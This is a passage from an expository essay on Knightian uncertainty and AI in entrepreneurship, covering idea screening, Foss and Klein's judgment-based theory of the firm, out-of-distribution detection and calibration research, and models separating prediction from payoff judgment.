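| Source | Ideas | Real opportunities | Real ones that pass | Others that pass | Share of passes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
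| Entrepreneur | 20 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 47% |
| Machine | 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

If each real opportunity is worth $400,000 and a trial costs $2,000, the machine's list is far better than the entrepreneur's short list. Testing all 107 ideas costs $214,000 and finds opportunities worth $3.2 million. But if each trial costs $50,000, testing them all costs $5.35 million and loses money, while the entrepreneur's list still makes a profit. Having many ideas to test therefore helps where experiments are cheap, as in software, but can lead to losses where each experiment takes a year.

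Better screening helps in both cases. Ramoglou, Chandra and Jin recommend generating many ideas and then focusing on eliminating the bad ones, using rules of thumb suited to the market. A second screen as good as the first would raise the share of real opportunities on the machine's list from 7% to 39%, if the two screens make independent mistakes. Asking the same language model twice would probably help much less, because it is likely to repeat its errors.

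Ramoglou, Chandra and Jin want entrepreneurs to take the lead in eliminating ideas because they think people have a more realistic sense of what is possible than machines do. That may be true, but the 1997 review that Alvarez and Barney discuss gives some reason for doubt, since it found that entrepreneurs tend to be overconfident and to generalise from small samples. Ramoglou, Chandra and Jin suggest testing their approach with live experiments. People and machines could screen the same list of ideas before anyone launches a product from it. The experimenters would also have to launch some of the rejected ideas to learn how many good ones each had rejected.

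## 2004 to 2012: a theory of the firm based on judgment

The economists Nicolai Foss and Peter Klein want to drop the concept of opportunity, and their theory starts with what an entrepreneur owns. From 2004 to 2012, they and several co-authors used Knight's idea of judgment to explain why people with business ideas start firms instead of selling the ideas. Klein now uses the same theory to argue that AI cannot replace entrepreneurs.

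### Class and case probability

The theory draws on the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises as well as on Knight. In *Human Action* (1949), Mises divided probability into two kinds. An insurer has *class probability*. She knows how often houses of a certain type burn down, but nothing about a particular house except its type. Someone who knows some of the causes of a single event, but not all of them, has *case probability*. In one of Mises's examples, the American presidential election of 1944, a voter might have put Roosevelt's chances at nine to one, but Mises thought this only compared the election to a lottery. He held that case probability is "not open to any kind of numerical evaluation".

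Mises's brother Richard, a mathematician, also thought that a single person's probability of death had no meaning. Hoppe (2007) argues that Knight and Ludwig von Mises both held this frequency view of probability. The description fits Knight less well, because he accepted that people can calculate the odds for a perfect die without throwing it. *A Challenge to Ludwig von Mises's Theory of Probability* objects that Mises never clearly defines probability, which makes his view hard to criticise.

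But anyone can test such numbers by grouping them by forecaster, as Knight grouped a manager's decisions. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of 100 unrelated events and only 55 happen, she was overconfident. So a person's or a machine's estimates can be checked even if we accept Mises's distinction.

### Why nobody can sell a hunch

Many economic models treat capital as a single substance, which Paul Samuelson called "shmoo", that firms can mould to any use at no cost. Foss, Foss and colleagues (2007), in *The Entrepreneurial Organization of Heterogeneous Capital*, point out that an entrepreneur in such a world would have little to decide except how much capital and labour to combine. Real equipment is less adaptable. A bottling machine suits some drinks, can handle others after costly changes, and is useless for baking bread. It may also have uses that nobody has thought of yet.

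Those unknown uses are a reason to own the machine. If the shop owner rents it under a contract that covers only drinks, and then finds that it can fill jars with sauce, she has to bargain for permission, whereas an owner could fill the jars and keep the profit. Ownership is a simple way to hold the rights to uses that nobody could have listed in a contract.

But the person with the idea need not own the machine. The shop owner could sell her idea to a drinks company, or go to work there. Foss and colleagues argue that she often can't do either on good terms, because she can't prove that her judgment is sound. Suppose ten people offer the company their hunches. One hunch is worth $400,000 and the rest are worthless, but the company can't tell which is which, so it will pay at most $40,000 for any of them. If the person with the good hunch knows how good it is, she will refuse to sell, and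 the company will be left with the worthless ones.

This is adverse selection, and it assumes that people know the quality of their own hunches. Foss and colleagues add that someone may be unable to explain her idea well enough for others to assess it, even if everyone is honest. Foss, Klein and Murtinu, in *Entrepreneurial Judgment, Uncertainty, and Resource Mobilization*, apply this to raising money from investors, who may see a new project differently from its founder.

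She can still back the idea with her own money. Suppose the launch costs $100,000 and a success brings in $500,000. If she thinks the chance of success is 50%, she expects to gain $150,000. Someone who privately gives his own idea a 5% chance expects to lose $75,000, so he won't launch it unless he can use other people's money. Her investment therefore works as a bond, which shows others that she believes what she says. It doesn't show that she is right, because someone who is mistaken but confident will invest too.

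Owning a firm also makes it easier to experiment. The owner can change a recipe or move staff to another task without negotiating a new contract each time. A group of independent contractors could hire a consultant to direct their experiments, but any of them could reject the advice.

Foss and Klein (2004) conclude in *Entrepreneurship and the Economic Theory of the Firm* that someone without capital goods is not an entrepreneur in Knight's sense, and that financiers are entrepreneurs. Oddly, this means that if investors own the whole company, they are the entrepreneurs and a founder with no money is not, even if she invented the product and made every important decision. By this definition, an AI that devises a business for someone else is not an entrepreneur either.

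### What owners delegate and what they keep

In *Original and Derived Judgment*, Foss, Foss and Klein (2006) distinguished original judgment, which belongs only to owners, from derived judgment, which employees exercise when owners let them make decisions.

Owners can delegate many decisions, including what to sell and whom to hire. In *Internal organization*, a chapter of their book on the theory, Foss and Klein (2012) say that firms in fast-changing markets need employees at all levels to make decisions. The 2007 paper gives the example of a franchisee who discovers a local taste that leads to a new product for the whole chain. But employees who are free to find new ways of making money can also find new ways to waste or take it, and some will find ways to hide what they do.

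Rules that stop employees from misusing their freedom tend to discourage the good uses too. Suppose an employee who is free to choose her own projects finds improvements worth $50,000 a year and wastes $20,000 on pet projects. A strict rule might cut the waste to $5,000 but also cut the improvements to $25,000, leaving the owner $10,000 a year worse off. 3M lets some of its researchers spend part of their time however they like, in the hope that they will make useful discoveries by chance. An owner deciding how much freedom to give an AI agent faces the same trade-off, although she may know less about how an agent would misuse it than about how an employee would.

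Owners keep the right to decide whatever their contracts leave open. They can overrule or dismiss a manager, or sell the business. Foss and colleagues call them the "decision makers of last resort", however little they do from day to day. By this standard, a pensioner who never looks at her shares is exercising judgment, because she chose how involved to be. This describes her legal power fairly, although the manager does nearly all the thinking.

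### Klein on AI

Klein applied the distinction to AI in several talks and interviews in 2026. In February, he argued in *Entrepreneurship and Free Markets in the Age of AI* (Klein, 2026) that machines can only mimic the judgment and ownership that markets need. In July, he accepted in *The Economics of AI* (Klein, 2026) that they can exercise derived judgment on an entrepreneur's behalf, but said that an AI can never decide whether to be an entrepreneur. Baylor University's *AI and Human Judgment* (2026) reports his view that AI can recommend prices, assess risks and propose courses of action, but that people have to choose the goals and take responsibility for the results.

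Klein claims that an AI cannot choose its own ends, which is a claim about minds, and that it cannot bear a loss, which is a claim about property. The distinction between original and derived judgment supports only the claim about property. A hired manager has derived judgment. If she buys the company, her judgment becomes original, even though she thinks no better than before. Calling an AI's judgment derived therefore implies that the AI owns nothing, but does not show whether it decides better or worse than the owner.

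Klein bases the claim about minds on Mises's definition of action as purposeful behaviour aimed at chosen ends. An AI told to make a shop profitable has to choose many smaller goals, such as winning back office workers at lunchtime. It doesn't choose the goal of profit, but neither does a manager in the same job. Perhaps the difference Klein has in mind is that the manager could resign and do something else. Even so, a machine can pursue a goal well without having chosen it. The limit matters more when the owner has to decide what she wants, because a machine can estimate her chance of losing her house, but how much she would mind is partly up to her.

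van den Hauwe (2023), in *Why Machines Will Not Replace Entrepreneurs*, makes a much stronger claim about minds. He lists abilities that he thinks entrepreneurs have and machines lack, including coping with extreme novelty, guessing at explanations, understanding causes and having a will. He wrote that attempts to build machines that guess as people do had "in every case failed to reach even first base". The theorems that AI systems have since proved required good guesses about what might work, so that part of the list is out of date.

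He also relies on the *no free lunch* theorem, which implies that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a shop's sales have risen three days in a row. If every possible sequence of rises and falls is equally likely, sales are as likely to fall tomorrow as to rise, so nobody can predict them better than a coin toss. But this applies to entrepreneurs as much as to machines. People predict better than chance because real sales have patterns, which machines can use too.

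### If an AI could own a firm

The limit on property is legal, at least for now. Baker Botts' *Intellectual Property Report* (2026) describes courts as consistently refusing to treat AI systems as legal persons. Those cases concern inventions and creative works, but an AI without legal personality can't own a factory either. Legislators could change this, since companies already own property, make contracts and go bankrupt without being human.

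Suppose a country let an AI hold $1 million and invest it without anyone's approval. The AI would decide whatever its contracts left open, and its mistakes would reduce its own wealth. Its judgment would be original by the 2006 definition. Competition would also give AIs with better judgment control of more of the economy's resources, much as it does with people, whether or not the AIs minded losing money. If one such AI earned 10% a year and another lost 10% a year, they would have about $2.59 million and $350,000 after ten years.

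The bond would be less reliable. A lender trusts the shop owner partly because losing her house would hurt her. A designer could build an AI that works hard to avoid losses, but the lender would need a way to check this. An AI with $1 million that did $5 million of damage also could not pay for it. Companies can cause the same problem, so governments often require them to buy insurance.

If an AI could own and lose assets, Klein's only remaining objection would be that it had not chosen its ends, since somebody gave it both the money and the purpose. A charitable foundation that still follows its dead founder's instructions is similar. People may have good reasons not to want such an owner, but those are not reasons to expect it to invest badly.

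### Is the claim being falsified?

According to *Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026), the claim that AI cannot show entrepreneurial judgment is "in the process of being falsified" by any standard that could falsify it. The title alludes to the "God of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained. It suggests that defenders of human judgment likewise keep redefining it as whatever machines cannot yet do.

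There is some evidence of such a retreat. In 2023 van den Hauwe denied that machines could form hypotheses as people do. In the *Journal of Management Studies*, Ramoglou, Chandra and Jin accept that AI is excellent at producing ideas, but want people to lead in eliminating the bad ones. Ramoglou, Shang and colleagues go further in *Are Language Models Intelligent Enough for Entrepreneurial Work*, rejecting the common view that language models are too unreliable for work that needs a lot of judgment. But these are different people with different theories. Klein and his co-authors distinguished original from derived judgment in 2006, long before capable language models existed, so they didn't invent the distinction to escape the evidence.

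No performance by an AI could count against Klein's version. Even if an AI without property ran the world's most profitable company for twenty years, its judgment would still be derived. The claim therefore can't help an investor decide whether to follow the AI's advice.

*Entrepreneur of the Gaps* also connects judgment with the theory of search developed by the economist George Stigler. Suppose that each new business idea costs $2,000 to investigate and is equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to $100,000. If the best idea so far is worth b thousand dollars, investigating one more adds on average

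(100 − b)² / 200

thousand dollars. This equals the $2,000 cost when b is 80, so the searcher should stop once she has an idea worth $80,000. A program can easily follow this rule, but the rule requires knowing how the values of ideas are distributed, which is exactly what Knight's entrepreneur doesn't know.

Foss and Klein quote the economist Martin Ricketts on the difference between Stigler's searcher and Kirzner's entrepreneur. The searcher decides how long to rummage through an attic for a sketch that the family thinks might be by Lautrec. The entrepreneur glances at a picture that has hung on the wall for years and recognises it as a Lautrec. The example shows that search theory covers only part of what economists have meant by entrepreneurship. It doesn't show that only people can be entrepreneurs, because machines are good at recognising things too.

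Economists don't agree on what judgment is, which makes a test harder to design. Rapp (2022), in *From Knightian uncertainty to real-structuredness*, calls it "virtually a black box", because the theory describes what judgment does but little of what it consists of. In 2004 Foss and Klein suggested that judgment might be a service that improves decisions in new and urgent situations, and that people learn it and can't fully put it into words. This describes a skill that a learned decision rule could have. Klein has since distinguished judgment from good judgment, so an owner who decides badly still exercises judgment. An AI that owns nothing could then have the skill, while an owner with original judgment could lack it.

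Sarasvathy and Dew (2013), in *Without judgment*, question whether a theory of the firm needs the concept of judgment. Their first example is the Post-it note. 3M gave out large numbers of free samples in Boise, Idaho, and 90% of the people who tried them said they would buy the product. After that, it took little foresight to see that it would sell. Foss and Klein could reply that someone had to decide that the samples were worth paying for, but this was a much smaller gamble than a national launch.

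### Skill, luck and overconfidence

If judgment is a skill, people who have it should succeed more than once. A single success, as Knight noted, may be luck.

Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010) looked for such a skill in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship*. They studied founders of American companies funded by venture capital, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, and counted a company as a success if it went public or filed to do so. Founders who had succeeded before had about a 30% chance of succeeding with their next company, compared with about 20% for first-time founders and for those who had failed before.

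Past success is therefore only moderately informative. For example, we would see about the same figures if one founder in nine had a 60% chance of success each time and the others had a 15% chance. The average would be 20%, and founders with one success would succeed again 30% of the time. Two out of three founders with one success would be lucky founders from the group with a 15% chance.

Part of the skill seemed to be choosing the right industry at the right time. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Founders who had started a company in a good year for its industry were more likely to do so again. This skill is close to what Knight meant by judgment. But success also attracts investors, customers and good employees, so some founders may have succeeded again because others expected them to.

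The same method could compare human founders with AI systems. If the humans succeeded 20% of the time and the AI systems 30% of the time, a test would need about 150 companies of each kind for the gap to reach two standard errors. Letting AI agents run a few small shops is a start, but that is far too few to measure a difference of that size.

Camerer and Lovallo studied overconfidence experimentally in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). In each round, every student in a group decided whether to enter a market without knowing what the others would choose. If the market had room for four, the four highest-ranked entrants shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. With nine entrants, the group would break even because the five losers would lose $50 in total. With more than nine, the group would lose money.

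The ranking was random in some rounds and in others depended on puzzles or a quiz, which the students took only after making all their decisions. More students entered when skill mattered. Some groups consisted of students who had volunteered after hearing that skill would affect their earnings, and in these groups the entrants lost money on average in the skill rounds. They predicted fairly well how many others would enter, and often expected the average entrant to lose money. They seem to have overlooked the fact that the other volunteers also thought they were good at quizzes.

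Small bets by students are only weak evidence about people who mortgage their houses. But the entrants in the experiment bet real money on themselves and were wrong as a group, which shows why an entrepreneur's willingness to risk her own money is a poor guide to her judgment.

Baylor University also reports Klein's concern that AI will leave fewer people with the experience needed to develop judgment, because managers learn by making important decisions and living with the results. Gompers and colleagues' figures give some reason to doubt that one such experience teaches much. Founders who had failed before did hardly better than beginners, even though they had already run a company and investors had chosen to back them again.

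## From 2017: can a model tell that a case is new?

The students in Camerer and Lovallo's experiment lost money because they trusted their own skill too much. A learned decision rule can fail in a similar way, because it produces an answer even when an input is unlike anything in its training data. Machine-learning researchers have tried to expose such failures by building models that flag unfamiliar cases.

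Suppose the shop owner asks her ordering program how many bottles of her new drink to stock. The program might *detect* that the drink is unlike anything in its records. It might *measure the uncertainty* in its forecast, for example by reporting that she could sell anywhere from 5 to 500 bottles. Or it might *act well*, by ordering a trial batch of 40. A program can have one of these abilities without the others. One that detects that the drink is new may still order 500 bottles, and one that always starts with a small batch may do well without measuring anything. Worst-case rules and requests for help are ways of acting once the uncertainty is known, so detecting and measuring have to come before them.

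### Low confidence

A classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, usually computes a score sₖ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* formula:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016; presented at a conference in 2017) proposed flagging an input as new when the model's top class probability falls below a threshold. The softmax function computes these probabilities from the model's class scores. If three classes score 4, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of about 94%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term *out-of-distribution detection*.

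The formula divides 100% among the known classes, with no share for "none of these". When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. But real digits usually got even higher probabilities, so the top probability could still help tell familiar inputs from new ones. They measured how well it did this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher top probability than a randomly chosen new one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. The digit network scored 90% against noise, and a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles scored 95% against photographs of scenes. A program that labels parts of speech in newspaper text scored 80% against tweets, but only 61% against blog posts, which are more like newspaper text.

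The method therefore detects obvious novelty better than subtle novelty. Even a good detector raises many false alarms when new cases are rare. If 1 case in 100 is new, and a detector flags 90% of the new cases and 10% of the familiar ones, only about 8% of its flags are correct.

### How likely is the input?

A *density model* estimates p(x), roughly how common inputs like x are, and a detector can flag inputs for which p(x) is low. This seems more direct, because the model doesn't have to assign the input to a known class.

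Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained density models on the same kind of animal and vehicle photographs and tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models assigned a higher density to the house numbers than to the photographs they had learned from. One model needed 3.46 bits per dimension to encode new photographs of the familiar kind, but only 2.39 for house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher density, and each image has 3,072 dimensions, so a typical house number had a density about 2^3,300 times as high. Other kinds of density model made the same error. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign a higher density to the animals and vehicles.

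Part of the explanation is that some images vary less than others. Suppose daily strawberry sales follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 punnets and a standard deviation of 10, and a new product sells exactly 20 every day for a month. Each of those days has the highest possible density under the strawberry model. The month has a density about three million times that of a typical month of strawberry sales, even though sales that steady should look odd. A detector could also flag data that look too regular. But as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, there are several ways to define what is typical, and choosing among them can be arbitrary.

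### Disagreement among models

Another method is to train several networks on the same data and check whether their predictions agree. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) describes networks that were trained on digits and then tested on letters. Their predictions differed more for letters that looked unlike digits, and agreed most for the letter I, which looks like a 1.

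Researchers measure the disagreement with *entropy*, which for a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. The entropy of the average prediction splits into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

The average entropy represents chance in the outcome itself, or *aleatoric uncertainty*. The disagreement represents *epistemic uncertainty*, the part that more data or a better model could remove. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), researchers commonly use the split to choose which data to collect, to decide when to withhold a prediction and to detect new cases. For two models that predict whether the new drink will be a hit, it works like this:

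| The two predictions | Average prediction | Total entropy (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

An owner who saw only an average of 50% could not tell whether the models disagreed or all gave the drink even odds. The amount of disagreement between the models distinguishes these cases, much as Knight distinguished an urn whose balls nobody has counted from one known to be half red.

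When both models predict 0.9, their disagreement is zero, even if both are wrong for the same reason. For example, both may have learned from years when sugary drinks sold unusually well. A hundred more models trained on the same records might also predict 0.9.

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) accepts the mathematics of the split but argues that its parts are poor measures of uncertainty. One objection, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats, is that disagreement is not highest under complete ignorance. Disagreement is only about 0.28 bits when the models' predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but 1 bit when half the models are certain of a hit and half are certain of a flop. The even spread seems closer to complete ignorance. The 2026 paper also cites a 2025 finding that existing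 estimates of epistemic uncertainty become almost random when outcomes are noisy, as sales usually are.

Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, treat epistemic uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty as the same. They describe it with the lowest and highest probabilities in a set. Predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 give a range from 0.1 to 0.9, whereas two predictions of 0.5 give no range. With a single probability, someone who has little confidence that the drink will succeed must be confident that it will fail, but a range lets her have little confidence in either outcome. The maxmin rule could use the range directly. However, two models that share a mistake and both predict 0.9 also give no range.

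### Checking a measure of ignorance

Epistemic uncertainty can also come from a model treating different cases as alike. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) defines it as the real variation among cases that a model puts in the same group. Knight's insurer had the same problem with warehouses that differed but were in the same class.

Suppose a program treats a group of new drinks as alike and gives each a 50% chance of success, but half actually have a 90% chance and the other half have a 10% chance. About 50% will succeed, so the program's record looks perfect. The owner could discover the problem by launching each drink in two similar towns. The two launches would have the same result 82% of the time, compared with 50% if every drink really had a 50% chance.

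Researchers can use this to check whether a model estimates its epistemic uncertainty correctly, but the check requires at least two outcomes for the same case, and a crucial decision in Shackle's sense has only one.

### What familiar cases can teach

The failures so far might just mean that nobody has found the right detector. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any method could succeed in general. To succeed by their definition, a method trained only on familiar cases must get arbitrarily close to the performance of the best detector in its family as the data grow. It must do so for every kind of new case under consideration, however common new cases are.

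They proved that this is impossible if new cases can look the same as familiar ones. In the simplest example, all new and familiar cases look identical, and the detector flags a share q of them. If new cases make up a share α of the future, its error rate is

(1 − α)q + α(1 − q)

The best policy is to flag nothing when α is 10% and everything when α is 90%. Each policy is wrong 10% of the time in its own situation. The training data contain no new cases, so we can't tell from them which situation applies. For any q, the error rates in the two situations add up to 100%, so every detector is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

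Fang and colleagues also proved an impossibility result for new cases that never look the same as familiar ones. It assumes that the family of detectors has limited complexity, that it can flag any given input, and that it can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. However many familiar cases the detector has seen, new cases may lie in the gaps between them.

Detection is possible under other assumptions, for example that the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images meet the first condition, but there are too many possible images for this to help much in practice. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved similar results for AUROC and concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

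Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They agree that a lack of overlap between new and familiar cases is not enough for detection, even with no limit on the family of detectors. But they show that detection becomes possible if new cases always lie more than a known distance τ from familiar ones. The detector can then accept any case within τ of a past one and flag the rest. It never accepts a new case, and its false alarms become rare as past cases accumulate.

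To use this, the shop owner would need a measure of distance, which depends on how she describes her products, and a value for τ, which she can't get from records of familiar products. This is Knight's problem of classification again. The theorems show that no amount of familiar data can solve it without further assumptions, and this limit applies equally to people who have only the same data.

### Answering the wrong question

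The learnability theorems concern worst cases. Li and colleagues argue that popular detectors also fail in ordinary cases, because they rely on models built for another purpose. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns which features separate cats from dogs. An airplane may happen to have the features the classifier associates with cats or with dogs, and the training did not require it to learn what airplanes look like.

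In one test, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network's internal descriptions of dogs and cats overlapped, and a detector based on the distances between them had an AUROC of 54%. They also tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using several detectors based on confidence. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of new ones on average. Valdenegro-Toro similarly shows that a model that reads digits can give some pictures of clothes very low uncertainty.

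Disagreement among plausible models can become less useful for detecting new cases as the training data grow. Li and colleagues trained a classifier that keeps a range of plausible values for its settings instead of a single value for each. With more pictures of airplanes, dogs and trucks, the range narrowed, and the classifier got worse at detecting anything else. In the extreme, each setting has only one plausible value, so there is only one model left and no disagreement, even about objects the classifier has never seen. This requires the familiar data to be enough to determine every setting. A more flexible set of models could fit those data equally well and still disagree elsewhere.

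Density models have a different problem, because an input's rarity among familiar cases doesn't show whether it came from somewhere else. Suppose familiar measurements follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new ones follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model of the familiar data rates 2 and −2 as equally unusual. But a measurement of 2 is about 7 times as likely among new cases as among familiar ones, while −2 is about 400 times as likely among familiar cases. The detector can't distinguish the two values without information about what new cases look like.

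A developer can use examples to supply that idea. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Such examples help mainly with the kinds of novelty that someone has anticipated. Training on much broader data helps too. But even with their largest model, which had learned from images across the internet, any detector using its features would have an error of more than 5 percentage points on a difficult test.

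Training a model to detect new cases can also make it worse at handling them. When Li and colleagues trained a network to assign low confidence to unusual images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%. People often want a program to cope with changed conditions, not just report them. If the shop's program orders the right amount in a heatwave, the owner gains little from a warning that the weather is unusual.

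### Calibration and abstaining

Language models learn from text on a very wide range of subjects, and they can say "I don't know." One test of their confidence is *calibration*. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level.

Calibration doesn't measure how much a model knows about a particular case. If 20% of new businesses succeed, a forecaster who gives every business a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated, even though she can't tell a good business from a bad one. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) simulates agents that varied in how unsure they were about the reliability of their own starting beliefs. Bogdan could rank these levels of doubt perfectly by how much the agents' answers changed when a question was rephrased. Calibration error hardly tracked doubt, with a rank correlation of 0.04, because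 the agents were calibrated by design. In a real language model, though, changing answers are an imperfect sign of ignorance, since the model can repeat the same mistake however the question is worded.

Another test is whether a model abstains when it should. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining earns nothing. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above

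c / (1 + c)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should always guess. If each one loses 3 points, it should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. How often a model abstains therefore depends on both its estimate of its own reliability and the penalty for a mistake. The penalty c is small for strawberries but very large for a decision that could lose the owner her house, and she has to supply its value.

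### Questions with no determinable probability

Bogdan also wrote questions that were meant to have no determinable probability. They included forecasts without close precedents, puzzles about invented facts, moral dilemmas and games against unknown opponents. He screened 36 of them on four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large. All four answered "cannot be determined" to six questions, which he kept. They all gave the same definite answer to five others, which he replaced. He then asked each model every question five times, and replaced three more questions because the models gave the same definite answer more than 80% of the time.

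The main experiment used 31 of these questions and 14 control questions about arithmetic and known odds. Seven models answered each question five times under each of five instructions, for a total of 7,875 responses. The instructions ranged from answering directly to reasoning for about 15 steps or with no limit. For the 31 questions, Bogdan counted only "cannot be determined" as correct.

| Instruction | "Cannot be determined" on the 31 questions |
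|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Up to 3 steps | 66.5% |
| About 7 steps | 64.7% |
| About 15 steps | 64.4% |
| No limit | 62.1% |

Reasoning lowered the rate by 12.7 percentage points on average, but lowered accuracy on the control questions by only 1.7 points. Most of the effect came from mid-sized models, including Qwen2.5-14B, whose rate fell by almost 40 points. The effect was weaker in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and the two weakest models showed no drop or even improved.

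Bogdan concludes that reasoning makes models build confident answers to questions that have none. This may be true of some answers, but reasoning could also have lowered the score by helping models answer questions that can be answered, which would be less worrying. One sample question asks whether Africa's free trade area will raise trade within the continent above 30% of total African trade by 2030. A forecaster who knew the current share and its recent growth could reasonably answer "no". Bogdan planned to take about 25 of his full set of 79 questions from forecasting projects, where people routinely give such events probabilities. Another sample question defines an invented kind of mathematical sequence and asks whether a given sequence qualifies. Applying the stated inequality shows that it does. Bogdan replaced one puzzle after he found that models could solve it, but others like it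 may have remained.

The screening probably raised the scores too. One rejected question asked which type of asset would be the first to lose half its value, and 94% of the answers were commercial real estate. Bogdan attributes this to heavy coverage of the subject in the financial press. If so, the models agreed without good evidence, like the two models that both predict 0.9. Rejecting such questions removed many of the cases in which models are most likely to fail to detect gaps in their knowledge. Two of the four screening models also took part in the main experiment.

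The 77% suggests that these models can often notice when a question lacks the evidence for an answer, at least when "cannot be determined" is an option. It doesn't show that they can measure their ignorance, because they gave no probabilities or ranges. It shows even less about whether they can act well, because a business owner who answers "cannot be determined" still has to choose what to do. For example, one question asks whether a firm entering a market with three rivals that may retaliate should launch narrowly, launch broadly, or start narrowly and expand.

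### An estimate of the estimate

Knight wanted a decision maker to judge how far to trust her own estimate. A flag that a drink is new gives her a reason to trust the program's forecast less, but she can't tell from the flag how much less.

A developer could estimate how much less reliable flagged forecasts are by recording how they turn out, as Knight's employer could with a manager's decisions. If 120 out of 200 flagged forecasts turn out right, the program's success rate on such cases is about 60%, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. This meets Knight's demand where flags are common and results arrive quickly, as at a large chain that tries hundreds of products a year.

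With only eight flagged decisions about factories, the standard error would be about 18 points, and adding the program's record on new flavours of ice cream would not help much.

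## From 2018: is Knightian uncertainty more than distribution shift?

Even with a perfect forecast for her new drink, the shop owner would have to work out what success or failure was worth to her. In *Prediction Machines*, a 2018 book on the economics of AI, three University of Toronto economists left this part of the decision to people. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) put the idea into a model in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*.

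They treat recent advances in AI as advances in prediction, which they define as using known information to generate new information. They call finding the payoffs *judgment*. Knight used that word more broadly, so *payoff judgment* is a clearer name.

One of their examples is a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. Suppose approving a fraud costs $500 and refusing an honest customer costs $20 in lost goodwill. The bank should then refuse any payment with more than about a 4% chance of fraud. If refusing an honest customer really costs $100, the threshold rises to about 17%. A better fraud detector would not help the bank choose between these thresholds.

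### A safe choice and a risky one

In the model, a safe action always pays 4 and a risky one pays either 10 or −5. Suppose the shop owner's drink will catch on with either office workers or teenagers, with equal probability. She has not worked out what running either business would be worth to her, so for each group the risky action is equally likely to pay 10 or −5.

| What she knows | What she does | Expected payoff |
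|---|---|---|
| Neither the group nor the payoffs | Plays safe, since the risk averages 2.5 | 4 |
| The group only | Plays safe, since the risk still averages 2.5 | 4 |
| The payoffs only | Takes the risk if it pays 10 with both groups (a 1 in 4 chance) | 5.5 |
| Both | Takes the risk if it pays 10 with the actual group (a 1 in 2 chance) | 7 |

Prediction alone adds nothing for her, but it adds 1.5 once she knows the payoffs. Payoff judgment adds 1.5 without prediction and 3 with it. In the model, prediction and judgment usually make each other more valuable, except for someone who works out payoffs so quickly that she would examine every possibility in advance anyway.

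Judging the payoff takes time. If each month of delay reduces the payoff by 10% and she already knows the group, she should keep thinking as long as she has at least a 12% chance of reaching an answer each month.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that learning the state reveals nothing about the payoffs, so prediction has no value by itself in their model. A shop owner can usually learn most of the payoffs from a sales forecast in dollars. The assumption fits better when she is deciding whether to risk her house.

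They also assume that only people can supply payoff judgment, since an AI had no way to "impute a utility function that resides with humans" beyond simple experiments. But they accept that programmers can build payoffs into a machine once someone knows them, as with self-driving cars. They speculate that machines will handle both common situations, where people know the best action, and the rarest ones, where nobody knows anything better than a safe default. People would handle the situations in between. This nearly reverses the claim that the most unusual decisions must stay with people.

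### When a machine learns the payoffs

Machines can now estimate payoffs from people's choices, as Christiano and colleagues did for backflips. Suppose a program knows which group will buy the drink, and its reward model is right with probability q about whether the risky action pays 10 or −5. If the program does whatever the reward model favours, the expected payoff is

½[10q + 4(1 − q)] + ½[4q − 5(1 − q)] = 7.5q − 0.5

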